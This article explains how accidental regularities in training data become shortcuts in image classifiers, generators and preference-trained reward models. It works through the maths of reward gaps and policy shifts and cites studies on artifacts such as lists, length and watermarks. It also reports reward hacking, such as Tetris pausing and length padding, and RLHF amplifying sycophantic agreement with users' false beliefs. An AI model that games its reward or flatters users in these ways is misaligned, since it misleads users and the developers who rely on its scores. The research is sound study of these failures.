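# How Dataset Artifacts Become Part of a Model's Concept of What Humans Want

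## What a dataset artifact is and how models learn preferences

Machine-learning models learn categories from examples, and they also learn regularities that are in the examples by accident. AI Weirdness (2019) reported that StyleGAN, an image generator from the chip company NVIDIA, produced cats with white block lettering across them because its training pictures came from the internet and some had joke captions. The lettering appeared often enough for the network to learn it without anyone specifying it as a feature of cats.

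The same can happen when the category is "the answer people prefer". Developers train chat assistants partly on records of which of two answers a person chose, and these records also contain accidental patterns. The chosen answers may be longer or use more bold type, for reasons that have little to do with why people chose them. The consequences go further than with cats because training rewards the assistant for reproducing these patterns, whereas an image generator that has learned an accidental pattern just reproduces it now and then.

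### Artifacts, noise, shortcuts and reward hacking

A *dataset artifact* is a regularity in the data that comes from how people collected or labelled them, and not from the thing the data should teach. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out a simple mathematical version. Take film reviews with two labels, positive and negative, and suppose that in unbiased data the word "amazing" carries no information by itself: half the reviews that contain it are positive. Now let the person who assembles the dataset draw reviews one at a time. Whenever a negative review with "amazing" in it comes up, that person throws it back with probability *r* and draws again. Among the reviews with "amazing" that end up in the dataset, the positive share is

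$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

This is one half when *r* is 0 and two thirds when *r* is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as *r* does. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so collecting more reviews in the same way reduces the random scatter around the wrong value but doesn't change that value.

Random label noise behaves differently. If annotators (the people who label data or choose between model answers) sometimes click the wrong button at random, the errors affect both labels alike, so an uninformative word stays uninformative. Real patterns get weaker, but a larger sample makes them detectable again.

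Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single simple feature and the label as spurious, because meaning in language comes from how words combine. They concede that a system built only to sort reviews should use the word "amazing". Their assumption is too strong for preferences, since people may simply like short answers. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead defines an artifact as anything in the two answers that affects the choice without depending on the prompt, such as length, bullet points or a stock opening phrase. This also includes features people may actually want, so neither definition always separates artifacts from real preferences.

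In an example from Liu and colleagues, 80% of the winning answers in a dataset are the longer ones, so a model can predict people's choices with 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The artifact is the surplus of long winners in the data. Token count is a *shortcut*, a feature that the model relies on because it predicts the label in training, though it fails when the data change.

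Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, so it had learned position. Shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more data of the same kind can't show which of these rules a network has learned. In a more serious case, a pneumonia detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and made reasonably good predictions from how common pneumonia was at each one.

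A model can learn a shortcut without a dataset artifact. For example, a network that detects grass instead of cows exploits the fact that cows often stand on grass, more than a mistake in data collection. An artifact becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it.

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of shortcuts in systems that learn by reward, and mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so as never to lose, instead of learning to play. The flaw in that case was in the scoring rule, not in a dataset. Deng and Yang (2024) use the term "data-induced reward hacking" for cases where the flaw comes from the data, and their example is again length. The reward learns to favor length because the preferred answers in its training data were more often the long ones, and the assistant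 then pads its answers to score well.

### Three senses of having a concept

Saying that a network has the concept of a cat can mean that it recognises cats, generates typical cats, or is trained to produce whatever scores highest as a cat. An artifact has a different effect in each case.

When a network recognises images, its reliance on an artifact goes unnoticed until the artifact or the category appears without the other. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow at the beach, and one that labelled a lush, hilly, empty landscape a "herd of grazing sheep".

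A network that generates typical members of a category will reproduce an artifact about as often as it appears in the training data, if the network matches that data well. StyleGAN, for example, put captions on some of its cat images but not others. This fault is usually mild, and generators have become very good at producing typical members. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) used that success to respond to the worry that a learned version of human values would leave out something vital. Grace pointed to a website of generated faces, where almost none were misshapen and none lacked a nose, and suggested that a model might learn values as closely as models learn faces.

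The faces on that website are evidence about what a model can generate, but searching for the highest score is more demanding, because the highest-scoring example may be far from a typical one. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) ran such a search at Google in *Inceptionism*. They started from random noise and adjusted the picture step by step to raise an image classifier's score for a dumbbell, while requiring neighbouring pixels to correlate as they do in photographs. The resulting dumbbells had a weightlifter's muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arm only accompanied dumbbells in the training photographs, but it had become part of what a high-scoring dumbbell looks like.

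*Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article on the same technique, explains that searches of this kind are informative because they separate what causes a network's response from what only accompanies the cause. It also reports that, without constraints on the picture, the search ends in noise and fine repetitive patterns that occur in no photograph but to which the network responds strongly. The search can therefore exaggerate an accident in the data or produce patterns that were never there. Only the exaggerated accident is a dataset artifact, but keeping the search close to ordinary examples helps with both problems.

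In the dumbbell experiment, researchers kept the classifier fixed and altered a picture. Preference training works similarly, but it alters a language model instead of a picture.

### From an annotator's choice to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that has already been trained on good example answers. The model receives a prompt *x* and writes two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and an annotator chooses one. The two answers and the label marking the annotator's choice make up a *preference pair*.

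From a large collection of such pairs developers train a *reward model*, often a copy of the language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*). Annotators never supply scores, only choices, so some assumption has to connect the two. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It makes the chance of choosing one answer over another depend only on the difference between their scores:

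$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)), where *y*_w is the answer that won and *y*_l is the one that lost. This calculation doesn't include the annotator's reasons, so an answer that won because it was correct counts the same as one that won because it looked tidy.

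The last stage trains the *policy*, the model that writes the answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

that is, the average score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The symbols π and π_ref stand for the policy and that starting model, the KL divergence measures how far apart their answer probabilities are, and β sets how much drift costs. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies. It limits how far the policy can chase an artifact, but it holds back real improvements by the same rule.

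Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the fact that the best policy under this objective implies a score for every answer. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing the answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the score into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and more stable training. However, the method still trains on the same preference pairs, including any artifacts in them.

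### Where an artifact enters the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference dataset into three factors, which in the notation above are

$$\underbrace{P(x)}_{\text{prompts}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y_1,y_2 \mid x)}_{\text{answers}} \cdot \underbrace{P(\text{choice} \mid x,y_1,y_2)}_{\text{labels}}$$

Someone writes a prompt, models produce candidate answers, and an annotator picks one. An artifact can come in at any of these steps.

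A dataset's prompts can create artifacts. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, with length held constant. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. Hostility to the environment seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalize sustainability even in answers to questions about the environment.

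The answers matter because an annotator can only express a preference about something that differs between them. Annotators for Community Alignment and another dataset, PRISM, were given the same instruction, to hold conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers were drawn independently from 21 language models, and they differ in style, tone and whether they engage with the question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with "diverse values", and those differ more in content. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. The way developers sample answers also determines which features occur together. If the more careful answers in a dataset happened to be the ones with headings, every vote for care would also count as a vote for headings.

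Who labels the answers, and in what setting, can reverse a preference. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote, refusing was associated with a 31-point lower win rate. Strong examples of this feature were proper refusals of toxic requests, which often lost to an unsafe answer. In HH-RLHF, another widely used preference dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests was associated with a 14-point lower win rate. Movva and colleagues caution that all these figures are correlations and may not show what moved the annotators. This makes little difference in training, because a model can learn a feature that predicts the choice whether or not the feature caused it.

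### Telling an artifact from a real preference

For the hard cases, a workable test is whether people would keep the preference if they knew that only that feature had changed. Changing nothing else rules out a preference for something that usually accompanies the feature, and telling people so keeps them from reading the feature as a hint about something else.

The aversion to sustainability very probably fails the test, because nothing suggests that these annotators would mark down an otherwise identical answer for including relevant environmental advice. The votes against refusals probably pass, because a visitor who asks for something forbidden seems to want it, and would be unlikely to change the vote on learning that the refusal was the only difference. Whether those votes are an artifact then depends on whom the data should represent. They are a fair record of what Arena's voters like,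 but as a measure of what the public wants from an assistant, they are skewed by who chose to vote.

Bulleted lists are a harder case. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from a collection that many open reward models train on. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. There are at least three possible explanations. People may find lists easier to read, in which case the preference should survive the test. They may take a list as a sign that the answer is thorough, in which case the preference should fade once they know that the content is the same. Or the preference may be a habit of the job, since someone with a long queue of answers to judge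 might favour whatever is quick to skim, but feel differently if they had asked the question themselves.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of changing one feature by using *edited pairs*, two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. A language model rewrote each answer as a list and then rewrote the list back into prose, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs. People favoured the lists about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate among the five features in the study. The link between lists and people's choices was also stronger in these pairs than in the original training pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people choose lists only because they accompany better content.

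It remains unclear whether participants would still prefer lists if they knew that only the layout differed. The instructions asked for careful judgements and detailed justifications but did not mention that layout might be the only difference, so some participants may still have taken the list for a sign of effort. The questions were also single sentences of a kind well suited to list answers. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs, and no other feature they measured divided annotators as much. For short factual questions, then, most people do seem to prefer lists, but a sizeable minority does not. A reward model that has learned only that lists score higher will also favour them in a letter of condolence, where few of the same annotators would endorse that preference.

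## Why fitting preference data teaches the artifact

A reward model that scores lists higher even in a letter of condolence may still fit its training data well. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that the surface cues reward models exploit do predict the chosen answer in the data, so a model that uses them fits better than one that ignores them. The Bradley–Terry model and the penalised objective are simple enough that we can calculate how much a cue adds to the reward and how far the policy then moves towards it.

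### From a win rate to a score gap

Suppose that the two answers to each prompt have the same content, but one is a list and the other is prose. People choose the list 65.5% of the time, the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues found in their sample. If the reward model can tell lists from prose and nothing else, it has only one number to fit, the gap *d* between the score of a list and the score of prose. Its average loss is

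$$-0.655\,\ln\sigma(d)\;-\;0.345\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(*d*) − 0.655, so the loss is lowest where the predicted win rate equals the recorded one. Solving for *d* gives

$$d=\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345}\approx 0.64$$

The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers lists or 65.5% of people always want them and the rest never do, so a single score can't represent that disagreement.

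### From a score gap to a changed policy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Add a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to the probability of each answer to zero:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

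The best policy is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and then rescaled. The rescaling cancels in a ratio, so the odds of writing a list grow by a factor of exp(*d*/β).

A model that wrote lists in 10% of its answers has odds of 1 to 9 of writing one. At β = 1, those odds grow by a factor of about 1.9, which raises the share of lists to 17%. At β = 0.1, they grow by that factor to the tenth power, about 608, and the share rises to 98.5%. The table gives the share at the optimum for a few other cases.

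| Lists in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 20% | 86% |
| 10% | 17% | 29% | 73% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 78% | 96% | 99.8% |

With β = 1 and a starting model that writes lists half the time, the trained policy uses lists exactly as often as people chose them. With the same starting model and any smaller β, it uses lists more often than people chose them. This happens with real preferences as well as artifacts, so if a third of people wanted prose, they would almost never get it.

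Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so only the ratio of the gap to β matters. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies. Small values of β occur in practice (Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 in one experiment), but real training runs may stop well short of the optimum, so the table is better read as showing the direction and limit of the pull than as a forecast.

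It also assumes that the gap is the same on every prompt and that, apart from the gap, the scores of lists and of prose are spread in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out what happens without these assumptions. The paper is about an assistant's agreement with a user's false beliefs, but its theorem holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. The share of answers with the feature rises exactly when the average of exp(score/β), taken over the starting model's answers, is higher for those with the feature than for those without it.

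A majority of wins doesn't guarantee this. Suppose lists beat nine out of ten prose answers 60% of the time, but the tenth prose answer is outstanding and beats a list 99% of the time. Lists win 54% of all comparisons. But the outstanding answers score so far above everything else that even at β = 1 the policy moves towards them, and lists fall from 10% of answers to about 1%. The shift also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary. If it never writes lists, their probability stays at zero whatever the factor is.

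### Reproducing an artifact and amplifying it

Developers could also skip the reward model and train the policy to imitate the chosen answers. Suppose a starting model writes lists 10% of the time and each pair consists of two of its answers. Then 1% of the pairs contain two lists and 18% contain one. If the list is chosen in 65.5% of those mixed pairs, lists make up 1% + 0.655 × 18%, or 12.8%, of the chosen answers, and a good imitator will write lists at about that rate. StyleGAN reproduced captions in the same way. If developers instead use the same labels to train a reward model, and then train a policy against it at β = 0.1, the policy writes lists 98.5% of the time.

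Imitation can also exaggerate a tendency in the data. A model that always gives the most probable output turns a 65.5% tendency into a certainty. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work that found image classifiers exaggerating the link between gender and activity beyond its rate in the training data. A generator that samples its outputs is meant to match the frequency in the data, so exceeding it is an error, whereas exceeding it is optimal for a policy trained on scores. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising the average score pushes the policy towards a few outcomes, and the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. If all else is equal and there is no penalty, the best policy writes only lists, even when the gap in score is 0.01.

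*Best-of-n sampling* doesn't change the model's weights. It draws *n* answers from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a list and lists always outscore prose, the kept answer is a list with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 34% for *n* = 4 and 81% for *n* = 16. The size of the score gap doesn't matter in this case, so a 51% preference for lists would give the same result as a 65.5% preference. In reality, other differences between answers also affect the scores, so a small gap changes which answer is kept less often than a large one.

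Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions accompanied by a user's mistaken belief or unfounded challenge. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As *n* grew, best-of-n sampling picked agreeing answers more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Selection therefore amplified the existing difference in scores, including when it favoured accurate answers.

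### When quality and a habit come together

In the first example, lists and prose had the same content, but cues usually come with other differences. Suppose one of two models writes better answers and ends each with a stock phrase that the other never uses. Annotators ignore the phrase and prefer the better model's answer in 70% of comparisons. A reward model that can't detect quality will attribute the whole preference to the phrase and assign it a reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is more than lists earned.

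This changes as the reward model becomes able to detect quality. Suppose the better model writes the better answer in 75% of pairs, and annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time. The better model then wins 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of comparisons, as before. Suppose also that the reward model has a rough estimate of which answer is better, which is right 90% of the time. It adds one amount to the score of the answer it estimates to be better and another amount for the phrase.

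When the reading favours the answer with the phrase, that answer is better 96% of the time and wins 87% of the time, a log-odds of 1.91. When the reading favours the other answer, the answer with the phrase is better 25% of the time and wins 30% of the time, a log-odds of −0.85. The score lead must equal the phrase's contribution plus the reading's in the first case, and the phrase's minus the reading's in the second, so the phrase contributes the average of the two log-odds, 0.53. The same calculation gives the following results for other accuracies.

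| How often the reading of quality is right | Credit for the phrase |
|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 |

The credit given to the phrase shrinks slowly at first as the reading of the answers becomes more accurate. A reading that is right nine times in ten still leaves more than 60% of the credit. This is statistically sound, because the phrase is extra evidence about which answer is better as long as the reading is sometimes wrong. It stops being evidence once the policy learns to add the phrase to any answer.

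The example relies on the 25% of pairs in which the better answer lacks the phrase. If the better model always wrote the better answer, and by the same margin, no number of comparisons could show how much of the preference was due to quality and how much to the phrase. Lamparth and colleagues explain that, in general, many different reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample, and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

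Some developers build preference data in nearly this form. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap method in which two models answer every prompt and the larger one's answer always counts as chosen, with no judge. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share *a* of its answers and the smaller one in a share *b*, then that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

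$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|a-b|$$

If bold type appears in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, for example, using it as the cue gives 75% accuracy. A larger dataset doesn't weaken the cue, and overall figures can hide it. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in mathematics but fewer in coding, the two differences may cancel in the total, but a model trained on the data can recognise the subject from the prompt and use both differences.

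When a 4-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the pairs, the chosen answer was longer 82% of the time. Another pair of models produced answers with almost no difference in length. Using only the formatting of their answers to maths problems, such as bold type and hash signs, a simple classifier ranked a chosen answer above a rejected one 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for a different pair of models, selected as an extreme case.

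Models trained on single-pair data matched the labels much more often than models trained on judged pairs from many generators, but gained less on benchmarks. One small model improved by 4.8 points on average with the judged many-generator data and lost 0.1 with the single-pair data. Curci and colleagues concede that they didn't remove the stylistic cues directly, so their evidence that the cues affect performance is indirect. They found that drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score for three of the four models they trained, but by much less than judged data did. This suggests that the cues explain only part of the difference.

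Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, saw a similar effect when they used GPT-4o's answers as chosen and answers from the model being trained as rejected. The training loss fell to near zero within the first few steps. They suspect the model had learned to recognise style, since a linear classifier could also separate the chosen and rejected answers by a wide margin.

### Random and systematic errors in the labels

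If people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time and a faulty interface flips 20% of the labels at random, the recorded preference is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The score gap between the answers falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but the preferred answer still scores higher. Flipping a share *f* of labels at random multiplies each preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2*f*, which is 0.6 here, so every preference keeps its direction as long as fewer than half the labels flip. With 20% flipped, detecting a slight preference with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

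When preference data lean systematically, as in the film-review example, more comparisons make the estimate more precise but don't remove the lean. If lists win 65.5% of the time, 100 pairs give an estimated gap of 0.64 with a standard error of 0.21, and 10,000 pairs give the same gap with a standard error of 0.02. Shapira and colleagues analyze a reward model with unlimited data, and the lean remains in full.

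Annotation errors are random only if they don't correlate with features of the responses. A tired annotator who clicks at random slightly weakens every preference in the data, but one who starts choosing whichever response is quickest to skim adds a preference for headings and short paragraphs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that such errors can bias the learned reward when working conditions shift many annotators in the same direction. It is disputed whether a more capable learner could recognise this bias and discount it.

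### Why easily read features come first

A reward model that can judge accuracy may still rely on length, because networks tend to learn easy features early in training, a tendency called simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined two pictures into one, a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digits. Larger networks and several standard remedies didn't change this. But the 2026 paper found that the most important components of networks trained on this task do respond to the vehicles, so a network can learn a harder feature without its output depending on it.

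LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that an easy feature can crowd out a harder one in a small network. The correct label in their data depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and the shortcut's weight grows exponentially. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which slows further learning while the real rule is still weak. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them and right on nearly all the other examples, even with enough data to learn the real rule had there been no shortcut. The proof doesn't apply when exceptions are a fixed share of the data, but preliminary evidence indicates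 that the network then eventually learns the rule while keeping the shortcut.

The Bradley–Terry loss has the same property. Each pair changes the model's weights in proportion to 1 − σ(lead), where the lead is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training. Once length alone gives a long preferred response a lead of 3, the factor falls to 0.05, and the pair does little to teach the model about accuracy. If a short preferred response trails by 3, the factor is 0.95. After the model learns to favor length, it therefore learns mostly from the pairs where length predicts the wrong winner.

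Preference models do behave like this. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using votes as labels. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won and 57% on pairs where the shorter one had. A model that judged by length alone would have scored 100% and 0%, so the models were already using other features, but length had a large influence. As training went on, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose steadily on the second. Length had less influence with more data and larger models, but the predictions still followed length more closely than the votes did.

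More data doesn't always favour the feature that developers want, however. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

$$\text{bits to describe the rule}\;+\;N\times\text{extra bits per example}$$

where *N* is the number of examples and the extra bits measure how far the rule's predictions are from the true probabilities. To take invented numbers, suppose that a crude shortcut costs 100 bits and 0.3 extra bits per example, the intended rule costs 1,000 and 0.1, and an intricate artifact costs 10,000 and nothing extra. The shortcut is cheapest up to 4,500 examples and the intended rule from there up to 90,000. Beyond that the artifact is cheapest.

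Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits whose colour and watermark also predicted the label. The watermarks came from a bank of random patterns, so using them meant memorising the bank. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a separate test with informative watermarks, they relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermarks once there was enough data to make memorising them worthwhile. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976, although the switches were gradual. If this carries over to preference data, enlarging a dataset could reduce a reward model's reliance on length while teaching it some elaborate habit of the annotators.

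*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how training unfolds, raises the possibility that networks favour simple patterns only because those patterns occur most often. Simplicity and frequency are hard to separate in the case of length, which is easy for a network to detect and differs in almost every pair. The strength of the bias also depends on the training algorithm. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks learned digits from pictures that also contained a misleading pixel. Standard gradient descent did better than Muon, a newer method, when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright, because Muon learned the digit shapes and the pixel at the same time.

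### Features that never differ within a pair

A model can learn to credit a feature only from pairs in which one answer has it and the other doesn't, however easy the feature is to read. If both answers end with the same stock phrase, whatever the phrase adds to their scores cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one from the other. Curci and colleagues use this point to defend their choice of formatting features. They argue that if a task required a certain marker, both answers should contain it, and it would be useless for telling them apart.

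If the labels give no information about a feature, the reward model's score for it depends on the language model it started as, or on related features that did vary in the data. That score isn't necessarily zero. If every answer in a dataset is polite, for example, the reward model will still give a curt answer a score, and reinforcement learning may lead the policy to write one.

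## Case reports from image models: caption text, watermarks and picture scores

People can often see an artifact in a picture at a glance, which is one reason many of the early documented cases come from image models. Pictures also make it easy to test whether an artifact causes a model's behavior, because researchers can add a watermark to a photograph or remove one and change almost nothing else.

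### The StyleGAN cats

StyleGAN became known for its convincing portraits of people who don't exist, which it learned to make from photographs on Flickr. To show that the method worked on other subjects, NVIDIA's researchers also trained it on bedrooms, cars and a collection of internet pictures called LSUN Cat. The blog AI Weirdness reported that some of the resulting cat pictures had joke captions, and some had an imitation of the watermark of Shutterstock, a stock-photo agency, with the name misspelled. Many of the cats looked like Grumpy Cat, a cat famous online for her scowl. Some pictures also included people, who looked even worse than the cats. The same method had produced the convincing portraits, so the difference came from the training data.

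StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, which means that its developers train two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a picture, either real or generated, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make better estimates, and adjusts the generator to raise the estimates that its own pictures receive. If real and generated pictures arrive in equal numbers, the best possible estimate for a picture *x* is

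$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

where the two *p*'s are the probabilities of *x* among real and generated pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the training cats have captions but only 1% of the generated ones do. A discriminator that could see nothing but captions should then rate a captioned picture as 0.05/0.06, or 83%, likely to be real. The generator gains by adding captions until 5% of its pictures have them, at which point a caption is no evidence either way. If it overshoots to 10%, the estimate for a captioned picture falls to 33%. Training therefore pulls the generator towards the rate in the data, and it treats captions in the same way as whiskers.

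The misspelling fits this account. A pale band of letter-like shapes is probably enough to make a picture resemble the watermarked ones, whereas the exact letters affect only a few pixels in a small share of the pictures. The Grumpy Cat faces are a different kind of artifact. No single photograph of her has anything out of place, but she is greatly overrepresented in the cat pictures people post.

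### A horse classifier and a source tag

The StyleGAN artifact was visible in the output, but a classifier outputs only a label, so researchers have to find out what the label depends on. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this for two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that uses the statistics of small image patches. Both scored very well on horses in the standard test.

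The researchers used a method that divides a classifier's score *f*(*x*) among the pixels of the picture, so that the shares *R* add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The largest shares fell on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but often on the lower left corner for the Fisher vector model, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horses in this collection. Apparently nobody had noticed, since few people look through a whole dataset.

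A map of each pixel's share in a decision is only suggestive, so the team also edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". The standard test had not revealed this reliance on the tag because its pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures.

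The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading the questioner's face and couldn't answer without seeing it.

The tag was only part of the Fisher vector model's rule for horses. When Lapuschkin and colleagues used a computer to sort the pixel maps into groups, they found that the model also used the horse and rider in some pictures and the wooden hurdles of a riding course in others. The groups also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had passed the horse test. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. People had already looked at pixel maps for all 20 categories without noticing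 this.

The tag case is also easy to reproduce. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) describes a classifier trained to tell horses from zebras after the researchers added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures, or 5% of the whole set. That was enough for the classifier to learn the shortcut, and in one example removing the watermark changed its prediction from horse to zebra.

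### Cardboard boxes with Chinese lettering

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a similar fault in ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 categories. Many training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle that name a carton factory or someone to contact there, but none of the 50 carton pictures in the validation set do. ResNet-50, a standard network, recognised 48% of those 50 cartons, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

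The team then put a transparent watermark on every validation picture. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", so the network couldn't be recognising a particular factory's name. ResNet-50 now recognised 44 of the 50 cartons (88%), up from 24. Its accuracy over all categories fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

That second figure overstates the shortcut. If every lost picture had been classified as a carton, the network's average probability for "carton" should have risen by about 27 points, but it rose by 7.6. Much of the loss probably came from lettering that covered the object or made the picture look unfamiliar. The gain on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut, because covering a box with characters shouldn't make it easier to recognise.

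Every other model they tested also gained on cartons, by 27 points on average. One was CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns to match pictures with their captions and was not trained on ImageNet. It gained 12 to 16 points, which is only six to eight pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned the link from the web, since they found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP.

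### Why suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

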